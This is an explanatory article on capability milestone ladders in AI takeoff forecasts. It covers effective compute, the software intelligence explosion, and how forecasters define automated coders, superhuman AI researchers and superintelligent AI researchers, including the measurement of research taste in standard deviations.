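# Capability milestones beyond the best human researchers in AI takeoff forecasts

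## What milestone ladders are for

In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. Forecasters often describe it with a milestone ladder, an ordered list of defined capability levels with an estimate of the gap between each level and the next. The lower levels describe AI that can do the work of the best human programmers and researchers. The upper levels describe AI that no human can match, at first only in AI research and later in all mental work. The best-known ladder was published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In December 2025, the group published a new model to replace it.

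Forecasters use milestone ladders to convert gains in training inputs into levels of ability, which are the ladder's rungs. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considered an AI company that has fully automated its own research and then goes as fast as it can for a year, and asked what the resulting AI could do. His median guess was that the company would gain six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million) in effective compute, a training input. The size of that gain alone does not show whether the AI could outdo the best chemist alive, or by how much.

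Not everyone accepts the figure of six orders of magnitude. Anson Ho (2026) put the chance of even five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at roughly 15% in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

### Effective compute

Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Software, in this literature, means the algorithms and data that turn compute into ability. Gains in software efficiency are measured by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same ability. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may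 be worth ten FLOP with 2020 software.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. A year later, it has methods that reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, and enough new chips to use 10^27 FLOP in a training run. With the old methods, matching that run would take 10 × 10^27 = 10^28 FLOP, a hundredfold gain. Forecasters count such gains in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so the company has gained two OOMs, one from software and one from hardware. Nearly all the arithmetic in this field is done in OOMs because they let forecasters add gains instead of multiplying them.

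Ho's best guess is that software efficiency currently improves about tenfold a year, or one order of magnitude (OOM), with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The error bars in the studies behind that guess run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Greenblatt assumed about 1.2 OOMs a year from software and hardware together, so his six OOMs in one year equal about five years of AI progress at the ordinary rate.

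The unit has known defects. It works cleanly only if a software improvement cuts compute by the same factor at every scale, and at least some improvements don't. Ho cites an experiment that compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in small training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A second defect is that the unit can count gains from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a bigger one. Distillation lets a developer reproduce an existing ability with much less compute but does not give the developer a higher ability for the same compute, so some of the measured efficiency gains may not move a developer up a ladder.

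### The software intelligence explosion

Forecasts of five years of progress in one usually rely on a feedback loop. AI systems that do AI research improve the software, the better software yields more capable or more numerous AI researchers, and these improve the software again. If the loop makes progress accelerate without additional hardware, forecasters call the result a software intelligence explosion. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the part of *AI 2027* that deals with takeoff, concentrates on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. It assumes no growth in training compute.

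The loop accelerates only if the AI workforce grows fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists' models summarize that difficulty in one number, r, the returns to software research. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles r times, so doubling efficiency once requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). In the simplest version, the AI workforce grows in step with efficiency, so it does twice as much research per month after each doubling. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. For example, the ratio is about 0.7 when r = 2 and 2 when r = 0.5.

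Estimates of r fall on both sides of it. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put r between 0.4 and 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and thought it about 60% likely that progress would accelerate, at least at first. At the median, the acceleration would be slow, since by the formula above each doubling would take about 89% as long as the last. They also expected software progress to jump to about eight times its 2020 to 2024 pace as soon as the automated researchers start work.

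Ho objects that all such models credit software progress to research effort and leave out the growth of training compute. Most of the measured gain between LSTMs and modern transformers came from two innovations whose value rose with the size of the training run. Researchers with those ideas but no growing supply of chips would have gained much less from them, and automated researchers on fixed hardware would be in the same position. But Ho notes that some estimates of r are based on software progress of threefold a year, and his own figure of tenfold would raise them. Progress from better training data might also escape the compute bottleneck. He concludes that an explosion is less likely than he had thought, though still possible. That is reasonable, because the experiment behind his objection used training runs no larger than 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond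 them.

The AI Futures Project thinks research taste would drive an explosion if one came. It divides AI research into coding, meaning everything involved in carrying out experiments, and research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Even fast, free coding soon reaches a limit, because experiments still need chips to run on. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview of August 2026, Lifland recalled that in the group's model unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about fifteenfold. By the group's definition, researchers with five times better taste get five times as much out of each unit of experiment compute, so better taste keeps speeding up research after more coding has stopped helping. The rungs just above the best human researchers are therefore mostly about taste.

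### From shares of tasks to rungs

Early forecasters mainly wanted to predict when human-level AI would arrive. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil did so by estimating how many operations per second the human brain performs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated the compute needed to train something like a brain and counted algorithmic progress as extra effective compute.

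Davidson's 2023 report estimated the speed of the transition rather than its date. He measured AI by the share of cognitive tasks it could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020, and asked how long the world would take to go from 20%, a starting point he called fairly arbitrary, to 100%. To estimate this, he divided the extra effective compute needed to train the more capable AI by the yearly growth in effective compute. His best guess for the extra compute was four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. In his simplest calculation, human investment alone adds about half an order of magnitude a year, so the transition takes eight years. Once he included AI's own contribution to research and his uncertainty about the inputs, the median fell to about three years. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, also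 links effective compute to the share of labour tasks that AI can perform, and uses this link to estimate effects on output, consumption and investment across the economy.

The share of tasks that AI can do reaches 100% when AI does every job as well as a competent professional, and it stays there even if AI becomes better at every job than anyone who ever lived. GATE lets automated workers become more efficient and more numerous after that point, but its list of tasks stays fixed, which its developers name as a limitation. Davidson wrote that he had mostly studied the period before full automation, not after it. His best guess was that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after AI could perform all cognitive tasks, because such AI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold. He also conceded that his framework could not directly predict many strategically important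 milestones, such as superhuman skill at persuasion.

The AI Futures Project cites this gap in the literature as part of the case for its own model. It notes that Davidson's model and GATE both continue past full automation, but that neither team claims to have designed its model to handle that part well. Davidson and Houlden did model this period carefully, but they expressed the gains as an equivalent number of additional parallel workers, which the AI Futures Project considers a much less natural unit than quality of research taste. The objection seems right to the extent that adding a million competent researchers differs from adding one of unprecedented brilliance, and a forecast of what AI could do should distinguish between them.

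### Standard deviations

To place a milestone above the best human, a forecaster needs a scale that extends past that point. The common choice is the standard deviation (SD), the unit of spread within a stated population. If a skill follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, SDs convert into ranks. Greenblatt uses the example of a profession of two million people, in which the median person ranks about 1,000,000th. One SD above the median is the 84th percentile, or roughly rank 300,000; two SDs give rank 50,000, three give rank 2,700 and four give rank 63. Five SDs lie just beyond the best person in the profession. Each additional SD improves the rank by a larger factor, about sixfold for the second and more than fortyfold for the fourth. Six SDs would correspond to the best person out of 500 Earths, each with a profession of two million.

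Ranks don't show how much more a better researcher gets done. To estimate this, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that researchers' value follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Each SD then multiplies value by a constant factor m, so a researcher z SDs above the median is worth m^z median researchers. If m were 2, a number chosen only for illustration, a researcher three SDs above the median would be worth eight median ones, and a tenfold difference in value would span about 3.3 SDs anywhere on the scale. This assumption lets a forecaster ask people at AI companies how much better their best colleagues are than their median ones, then extend the same proportions beyond the best. The proportions may not hold there, and Greenblatt thinks it plausible that returns diminish sharply only a little beyond the human range.

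### How a ladder forecast works

The first step is to define the rungs. Between them, *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model use six, whose exact conditions differ somewhat between the two:

- Superhuman coder (SC): does the best engineer's coding, 30 times faster and in 30 times the numbers.
- Automated coder (AC): can replace a company's whole coding staff, a weaker requirement that has taken over from SC as the headline coding milestone.
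- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): does the best human AI researcher's whole job.
- Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR): leads the top human researcher by twice the top researcher's lead over the median one.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): leads the best human by twice the best human's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

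Next the forecaster estimates the gap between each rung and the one above it. Kokotajlo and Lifland measured these gaps in human-only years, the time that human researchers alone, with fixed hardware, would take to get from one rung to the next. The main alternative is Davidson's measure, orders of magnitude of effective compute.

The third estimate is how much AI helps at each rung. The AI R&D progress multiplier, which the AI Futures Project now calls AI R&D uplift, is the number of weeks of software progress without AI that equal one week with it, when neither side can add much compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 5 for SC, 25 for SAR, 250 for SIAR and 2,000 for ASI. Because about half of recent AI progress has come from more training compute, they treat a large software multiplier as speeding up overall AI progress by about half as much.

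Dividing the human-only time between two milestones by the multiplier gives the calendar time. In the interview, Lifland used a gap of three human-only years and a multiplier of 5, which gives about seven months. The real calculation is a simulation in which the multiplier rises along the way. If it reached 25 by the next milestone, the gap would take less than seven months, but more than the six weeks or so it would take with a multiplier of 25 from the start.

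The division is valid only because both numbers refer to the same stretch of research. A multiplier compares people with AI and people without it at one state of knowledge, with the same discoveries still to make. A multiplier of five does not mean that software progress will run five times faster than it did years ago, when easier discoveries remained. Lifland gave the example of an AI with a multiplier of a million that arrives when algorithms are already close to their limits. It would transform research if it were sent back to the present, but it would make very little progress in its own time. In the *AI 2027* model of when the first superhuman coder would arrive, his group had mistakenly treated a doubled multiplier as a lasting doubling of the rate of progress. Correcting this was one reason the December 2025 model gave later dates.

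That newer model simulates effective compute, coding ability and research taste together, including growth in chips, and records when the simulated AI passes each rung, instead of working through the ladder gap by gap. Lifland prefers it because he regards the older method's second step, estimating the human-only years, as its biggest weakness, since it is hard even to know how to ask anyone for that estimate.

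## The milestones that match the best humans

Estimating the distance between two milestones requires knowing exactly how each is defined, and forecasters have changed the definitions of the lowest ones. The conditions for both the coder and the researcher are weaker in the December 2025 model than in *AI 2027*.

### The coder and the researcher in AI 2027

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, a superhuman coder (SC) needs to excel only at the coding part of AI research. A company has an SC when it could use 5% of its compute to run 30 agents, which are copies of the AI that work on tasks by themselves, for each of its human researchers. These agents must also finish the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best coder.

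The speed condition applies to the total time a task takes, not how fast the AI writes or thinks. If the best coder needs 30 hours for a typical job, the agent must average one hour. An agent that writes code a hundred times faster than a person could still fail the condition if it has to redo most of its work. The agents must also beat other top coders at their own specialities by the same margin.

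An SC doesn't have to know which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected leading human scientists to direct large teams of these agents. They expected AI to master coding before experiment selection because developers can train on a great deal of human-written code and can generate more practice material when the answers are easy to check.

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to do the best human researcher's whole job, including selection, with the same breadth and 30-fold conditions on speed and numbers. Since coding is part of that job, the SC can't arrive later than the SAR. They could arrive together if coding were the last skill AI lacked.

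### The December 2025 versions

In its December model, the AI Futures Project defines the automated coder (AC) by imagining a present-day AI company that replaces all its human coders with an AI, which can use 5% of the company's compute. The AI is an AC if the company progresses as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. It has to match the output of the coding staff as a whole, but it doesn't have to match the best coder or be faster than anyone.

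The same model removed the 30-fold conditions from the definition of SAR. An SAR must now match the research taste of a staff whose researchers are all as skilled as the top one, using at most 1% of the company's compute. It must also qualify as an AC, using at most the 5% of compute allowed for an AC. The coding allowance is larger because AI companies now put more human labour into coding than into choosing experiments.

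So the group measures an AC against the staff a company actually has, and a SAR against a staff made up entirely of outstanding researchers. An AI that exactly equalled today's staff in both coding and taste would be an AC but not a SAR, so part of the gap between the two milestones is the gap between ordinary and outstanding researchers. In Kokotajlo's default run of the model, the AI reaches the taste of the median researcher at an AI company in May 2030, when its help with coding is worth as much as making every coder about ten times faster. He thought this sounded about right. The AI would still have to improve from the level of the median researcher to that of the best.

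### Automation defined by removal

Other forecasters ask how much a company would lose without its staff, rather than comparing the AI with individual people. For Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, AI research and development (R&D) is fully automated when removing all but a tiny number of people, say five or ten, would slow progress by less than 5% after a short time to adapt. He hesitates to remove everyone because AI might still be unable to do some small part of the work, which a few people could easily cover but which would become a bottleneck if nobody were left.

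Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 biological anchors report, uses a definition that allows a larger slowdown but removes all technical staff. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she repeats from her earlier predictions that AI R&D is fully automated when the leading company could fire all those staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the threshold "pretty arbitrary".

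An AI can pass either Greenblatt's test or Cotra's and fail the other, though Greenblatt's looks like a stricter version of Cotra's. One company's AI might do nearly everything except judge when a large training run has gone wrong and must stop, which eight people still do. Firing everyone but those eight would slow progress by 2%, so the AI would pass Greenblatt's test. Firing those eight too would let bad runs waste so much compute that progress halved, so it would fail Cotra's. At a second company, people might still add a little to every project. Firing all but eight of them would slow progress by 14% and firing everyone would slow it by 15%, so that company's AI would pass Cotra's test and fail Greenblatt's.

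Cotra also defines three milestones along the way. AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can make any progress there without people, parity when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would speed up progress. AI passed supremacy in chess long ago, since a human partner adds nothing to a chess computer. The losses from removing people and from removing machines can add up to more than 100%, because the two complement each other. For example, farming would stop completely without people, and Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines. She places her own 25% threshold somewhat beyond parity.

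An AC, by contrast, is only at parity with humans, and only in coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes AC as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At that threshold, the company is roughly indifferent between the two, so the AI alone would code about as fast as the engineers alone. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project guessed that coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers, would be about 20 when AC arrives. A company could therefore prefer the layoffs and still lose about 95% of its coding speed by making them.

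By those numbers, an AC falls far short of full automation as either Greenblatt or Cotra defines it, although the group wrote in December that an AC can "fully automate" a project's coding. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* wondered whether AI could speed up development 10 or 100 times before a company could do without its engineers. The group's guess implies that coding, at least, would have sped up twentyfold by then.

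Another reader objected, in the comments on the AI Futures Project's site, that no company ever faces this choice. A company that gave up either its engineers or its AI would fall behind its rivals and probably fail, so two people who disagreed about whether AC had arrived couldn't settle the question by imagining the outcomes. The reply acknowledged this weakness but said the alternatives the group had considered all seemed worse. A third reader suggested watching for the moment when spending on AI approaches the engineers' payroll. This can be observed, but a company might spend that much because AI makes its engineers more productive, without being any closer to managing without them.

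Forecasts expressed as a share of tasks don't translate into removal tests either. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note of February 2026 from an organisation that measures AI abilities, Thomas Kwa cut the AI Futures Model down from 33 parameters to 8. Human labour L goes only to the tasks that AI can't yet do. If f is the automated share of tasks and C is compute, research output is

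(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. Automating half the tasks has the same effect as doubling the human workforce, and automating 99% has the effect of multiplying it by a hundred. But if the company removes all its people, L is zero and so is output, however close f is to 1. An AI that had automated 99% of AI R&D in this model would transform research and still fail every removal test, even adequacy.

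Kwa assumed that f never reaches 1, one of several deliberately conservative choices. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off at 105%, so AI eventually takes over every coding task. Kwa finds that number somewhat arbitrary. The group argues that a ceiling of exactly 100% would leave people better than AI at some important coding tasks forever, which it considers unrealistic. That seems right in the long run, but the removal tests depend on the last 1%, and the argument doesn't show how long that would take.

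### What a coder would still lack

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four cases to estimate how far a company with a superhuman coder (SC) would be from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They assumed that the SC arrives in March 2027 and estimated the distance in human-only years.

| What separates the SC from a SAR | Probability | Time for humans alone (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | 15% | None |
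| New training environments that need no more compute than the SC's | 25% | 1 to 4 years |
| New training environments that need more compute | 30% | 2 to 15 years |
| A scientific obstacle | 30% | 2 to 15 years |

They give some weight to the first case because people are bad at guessing which skills machines will find hard. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many things people do effortlessly are difficult for machines, and vice versa. A great engineer and a great scientist might also share general skills, such as making plans and noticing when they are stuck, and differ only in what they know. In that case, an SC with the right knowledge would already be a SAR, or its coding skills might carry over to research without further training.

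In the two middle cases, the AI lacks research skills because nothing in its training taught them. Developers would have to build new training environments, where an AI practises tasks and receives a score. The AI might manage a team of SCs that tries to replicate a paper or improve on the best existing method. It might predict the result of an experiment before the experiment is run, or, with training data that stops six months ago, predict the most promising breakthroughs since then. But many such tasks have no clear right answer to score against. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that an SC must already have learned some tasks of this sort, such as writing clean, secure code that does what the scientist in charge intended, and that whatever worked there might work again with some tinkering.

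If the new environments take little compute to run, the developers only have to design, build and test them. But if training requires large teams of agents to carry out projects equivalent to years of work rather than months, it takes more compute than the company has, and the SAR is delayed until better algorithms reduce the amount needed.

The scientific obstacle is deeper because the training methods themselves fall short. Research, unlike engineering, may require learning from very little data. It may also be so much harder to evaluate than code that no extension of the old methods could teach it. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that such an obstacle would take years but not decades to overcome. They cited the progress from AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, to EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from far less data, and said it took about a decade. It took closer to five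 years, from 2016 to 2021, which helps their argument. But the example is weak evidence because games always supply a score, and the lack of one may be the whole obstacle in research.

The four probabilities assume that AI masters coding by early 2027, as does the median of four human-only years that the forecasters derived from them for an SC that isn't already a SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that most things that would prevent a SAR in 2027 would also prevent an SC. They did not make the same estimate for an AC, which is weaker than an SC and so less likely to be a SAR already.

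### One skill or two

Kwa's model has no separate milestones for coder and researcher. He thinks of early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves, and he leaves later research taste out. Fixing a faulty function takes a little planning, implementing an experiment takes more, and deciding which of three experiments to run or what a team should work on next year takes planning on a larger scale. The researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described their work as creating hypotheses, designing, running and analysing experiments, communicating, and studying other people's work. They distinguished the high-level planning of research directions from the detailed planning of experiments. But when they predicted what AI would automate, they all concentrated on software engineering.

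Kokotajlo and Lifland's four cases partly support Kwa's view. The expensive training environments differ from the SC's mainly in project size and length, and only the scientific obstacle, at 30%, makes research a different kind of problem.

Greenblatt's own trials, described in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), give some evidence for a real gap. He set AI agents to work on two very large software projects and one AI research problem. On the software projects, they did what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work. On the research problem, they made between a few days and a bit over a week of progress. They were poor at finding ideas, choosing which ones to pursue and dividing their time between them. The comparison is not entirely fair, since other people had already optimized the system the agents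 were trying to improve. But Greenblatt also found that AI taste and judgment were improving much more slowly than general agentic ability.

Greenblatt thinks the agents did so well on software because they could easily write tests and keep improving their work against them. This explanation doesn't separate coding from research, though. By taste he means good instincts in cases that aren't straightforward, including in software design, where taste is often the main bottleneck if the instructions are loose. An AC has to do those loosely specified jobs too. If Greenblatt is right, the hard part of becoming an AC overlaps with the hard part of becoming a SAR, and the two could arrive closer together than they would if they required separate skills. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in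 research taste, on tasks with verifiable answers. One of the project's forecasters took this as a reason to expect AC sooner too.

Kwa acknowledges that merging the two skills limits his model. It can estimate when AI will match human coders or researchers, but not what happens after that, and takeoff could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient. Forecasting capabilities beyond those of the best humans therefore requires a separate measure of taste, even if taste begins as an extension of coding.

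### How the definition moves the date

Cotra warns that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change in its definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Changing the milestone from SC to AC had a smaller effect. With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 model gave late 2030 for AC and December 2031 for SC. The difference of about a year is approximate because the AC date is the median of many simulations, while the SC date comes from a single run with every parameter at its median.

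The change of milestone obscures how far the group's forecasts moved. One of its *AI 2027* models put SC in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the assumed growth in AI abilities. The new model puts SC three and a quarter to five years later. Comparing the old SC date with the new AC date understates the shift by about a year.

People can also agree on a definition but disagree about what it requires. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both estimated the date from METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task, timed by how long it takes a skilled person, an AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo thought an AC would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person one year. He had previously required three years, and the change was one reason his date moved. Lifland's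 figure was 125 years. When he put it into a version of Kokotajlo's model, AC moved from October 2028 to December 2029. He thought Kokotajlo was requiring less reliability and counting time differently for tasks that many people do in parallel.

Greenblatt's forecasts are much less sensitive to the threshold. He gave a 30% chance of AI R&D parity by the end of 2028. Parity means that a company would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave perhaps a 26% chance of full automation by the same date, meaning that firing them would slow the company by only about 5%. Any company that has reached full automation has also reached parity, so these figures imply that if parity arrives by the end of 2028, there is about an 87% chance that full automation does too.

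The coding uplift that AC requires is less open to disagreement than the time horizon it requires. In the simple version of the August 2026 method, a forecaster subtracts 1 from the current uplift and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The full AI Futures Model puts the uplift at AC at 32, which lengthens the wait to about 25 months. That four-month difference is small compared with the fourteen months between the two readings of the time-horizon requirement. The group gives the uplift method the most weight partly because the value that corresponds to AC is clearer.

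## Defining a superintelligent AI researcher by the gap between top and median humans

An automated coder has to match a company's coding staff, and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to match its best researcher. The next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), has to be much better than any human researcher, so no person can serve as the standard. Forecasters instead require the SIAR to exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its median and best researchers.

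### Why forecasters measure in human gaps

Most tests stop being useful near the top of the human range, because an AI that gets nearly every question right scores about the same as one that is far better. Ranking AIs against humans has the same problem, since every AI better than the best human ranks first. Chess programs can play each other, which gives them ratings above the world champion's, but AI research has no such contest.

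People in the field have at least seen the gap between ordinary and outstanding researchers for themselves. Lifland told AXRP that people at AI companies have some intuition about how much research taste varies between their median and best colleagues, and his group estimates the gap mostly by asking them. The group uses this gap as its unit of distance and separately estimates how fast AI moves through the human range, based on other fields where AI has already done so.

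*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) can measure performance beyond that of human experts because it uses eight AI research tasks on which the best achievable score is far above what experts reach. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets their results, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. The model's score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours on one chip to reach a certain result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model tested, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

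This is almost the same unit as the AI Futures Project's research taste, the value a researcher gets from each unit of experiment compute. But the scale is still based on human performance, so once a model beats the expert's final score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this limit by comparing the newest models with an older one, Opus 5, and then using Opus 5's multiplier to convert back to the human baseline. They also measure only part of taste, since the tasks don't require deciding which problems are worth solving. To judge how far a model with a multiplier of 2.3 over a handful of experts is from a SIAR, one also needs to know where those experts rank among researchers.

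### Twice the gap in logarithms

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland compare researchers by the value of their labour. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) must lead the company's top researcher by twice as much as the top researcher leads the median one, "in log space". Doubling a lead in log space squares the ratio, so if the top researcher is worth R median researchers, a SIAR is worth R² top researchers, or R³ median ones. The SIAR must also keep the 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

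Measuring the gap by ordinary subtraction instead of logarithms would set a much lower bar. Suppose the top researcher is worth 3.25 median researchers, a lead of 2.25. Adding twice that lead would put the SIAR at 7.75 median researchers, or 2.4 top ones. With logarithms, it is worth about 34 median researchers, or 10.6 top ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland use logarithms because they assume that researchers' abilities are lognormally distributed, and so think the raw value of labour would fit the spread less well.

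The figure of 3.25 comes from a small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people rather than its median employee. The forecasters had guessed four times faster. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, and the median for research taste alone, leaving out engineering, was 3.25.

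The forecasters used the lower number for the SIAR because they expected engineering to matter little once AI could do all the coding. A SIAR would therefore have 3.25², or about 10.6, times the taste of the top researcher. They used the same square to set its AI R&D progress multiplier. A SIAR would need about a tenth of the experiment compute that a SAR needs to make the same progress.

Squaring also magnifies any error in the survey. If the true ratio for taste were 2, the SIAR would need only 4 times the top researcher's taste, whereas a ratio of 5 would require 25 times and the overall figure of 6.25 would require 39 times. With eight respondents, the median is midway between the fourth and fifth answers, so surveying one different friend could have changed it noticeably.

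The definition concerns skill and excludes limits on compute, but survey respondents estimated how fast research would go, and even brilliant researchers have to wait for their experiments to finish. The overall answer of 6.25 therefore probably understates the gap in the value of labour. The problem is smaller for taste, because better taste means getting more out of the same compute.

The same definition has a second wording that gives a different number. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the SIAR's lead over the top researcher is "2 doublings more" than that researcher's lead over the median one. Taken literally, this means doubling the human ratio twice, so a SIAR would have 4 × 3.25 = 13 times the top researcher's taste. The logarithmic reading squares the ratio instead, as their own calculations do. The two readings agree only if the ratio is exactly 4, which is what the forecasters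 had guessed for the overall gap before they saw the answers. At a ratio of 6.25, the literal reading gives 25 and the logarithmic one 39.

### From percentiles to standard deviations

The December 2025 model defines the SIAR by rank. The AI Futures Project asks the reader to imagine drawing a company's research staff over and over from the process that produced it, for example on parallel Earths. The forecaster finds the percentile that the AI would hold in this endless population, then uses the bell curve to convert the percentile into standard deviations (SDs) above the median. The 99.9th percentile, for example, is 3.1 SDs above it. Writing s for the number of SDs, an AI becomes a SIAR when

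s(SIAR) − s(top) = 2 × (s(top) − s(median))

The median researcher is at zero, so a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) must be three times as many standard deviations above the median as the top researcher is. It has the same compute budget as a SAR and must also qualify as an automated coder (AC), but it doesn't have to be 30 times faster or 30 times more numerous than human researchers.

The imaginary draws are needed because a real staff is finite. An AI better than the best of a thousand employees would be at the 100th percentile of that staff, which does not correspond to any finite number of SDs on a bell curve. In an endless population, somebody is always better, so the AI's percentile is always below 100 and can be converted to SDs.

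To convert SDs into taste, the model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and the 99.9th percentile's at 3.70, with taste distributed lognormally. Each SD therefore multiplies taste by 3.70^(1/3.1), or about 1.53. The top researcher is 3.1 SDs above the median and the SIAR is about 9.3 SDs above it, three times as far, so the SIAR has about 51 times the taste of the median researcher (3.70³) and about 14 times the taste of the top one (3.70²).

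On a lognormal scale, the two definitions require the same thing, and the answer doesn't depend on SDs. It is 14 rather than *AI 2027*'s 10.6 only because it uses a human ratio of 3.70 instead of 3.25. The literal reading of "2 doublings more" gives 13, which is close to 14 only by chance. SDs still matter for forecasting dates, because in the model, AI's taste rises by a fixed number of SDs for each order of magnitude of effective compute.

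On a bell curve, only about one draw in 10^20 would reach 9.3 SDs above the median, so a company of a thousand researchers would have to replace its entire staff about 10^17 times to find one such person. The percentile is a way of stating the definition, and nobody could measure it by sampling researchers. In practice, the model starts with the number of SDs.

### Which people the gap is between

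Both definitions depend on who counts as the median researcher and the best one. The best researcher in a larger group is further from the median, because a larger group contains rarer people. If each SD multiplies taste by 1.53, the size of the group considerably changes how capable a SIAR must be.

| Size of the group | Best person, SDs above the median | Best person's taste (median = 1) | SIAR, SDs above the median | SIAR's taste (best person = 1) |
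|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 9.3 | 14 |
| 2 million | 4.9 | 7.9 | 14.7 | 63 |

A startup of a hundred researchers would therefore have a SIAR when its AI had 7 times the taste of its best person. If the comparison group were instead a profession of two million, the size Greenblatt uses in his examples, the AI would need 63 times the taste of the profession's best person, who would be about three times as good as the startup's best. The same AI could qualify as a SIAR by the first standard but not by the second.

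A forecaster could instead take the surveyed ratio as given and leave the size of the group open. If the top researcher has 3.70 times the median's taste whatever the headcount, the SIAR has 14 times the top researcher's. The headcount determines how many SDs separate them. With 100 researchers, each SD would be worth a factor of about 1.76 and the SIAR would be 7.0 SDs above the median. With 1,000, it would be 9.3 SDs above. If an AI's taste rises by a fixed number of SDs per order of magnitude of effective compute, it would have about a quarter less distance to cover in the smaller company, although its research would improve by the same amount. People who answer a survey about "the best" and "the median" rarely say how many colleagues they have in mind.

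The gap also depends on whom the company hires. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI companies select their researchers, so their staff may not follow the lower half of a bell curve. They infer from salaries that the median researcher's lead over the weakest is much smaller than the best researcher's lead over the median. They think the effect is real but left it out for lack of time.

Under *AI 2027*'s rule, more selective hiring can lower the bar for a SIAR. Suppose that 1,000 applicants fit the model's curve and a company hires the best 500 instead of all of them. The best researcher is the same, but the median employee is now 0.67 SDs above the median applicant, so the best researcher has 2.8 times the median employee's taste instead of 3.7 times. A SIAR then needs less than 8 times the best researcher's taste instead of 14 times. If a company's researchers were all equally good, there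 would be no gap to double, and any AI that matched them would count as a SIAR.

The percentile method handles this better. In the same example it gives about 11 times the best researcher's taste, closer to the original 14. Removing the weaker half of the applicants makes exceptional people twice as common among those who remain, but they are so rare that this barely changes how many SDs they are from the median. The median also matters less here than in the comparison of labour values. This is an advantage of the newer definition, and it would also reduce the effect of a company firing its weaker researchers as AI takes over their work. *AI 2027* guards against part of that problem by fixing the number of researchers at what the company would have had without research automation, but that doesn't determine how good the median researcher is.

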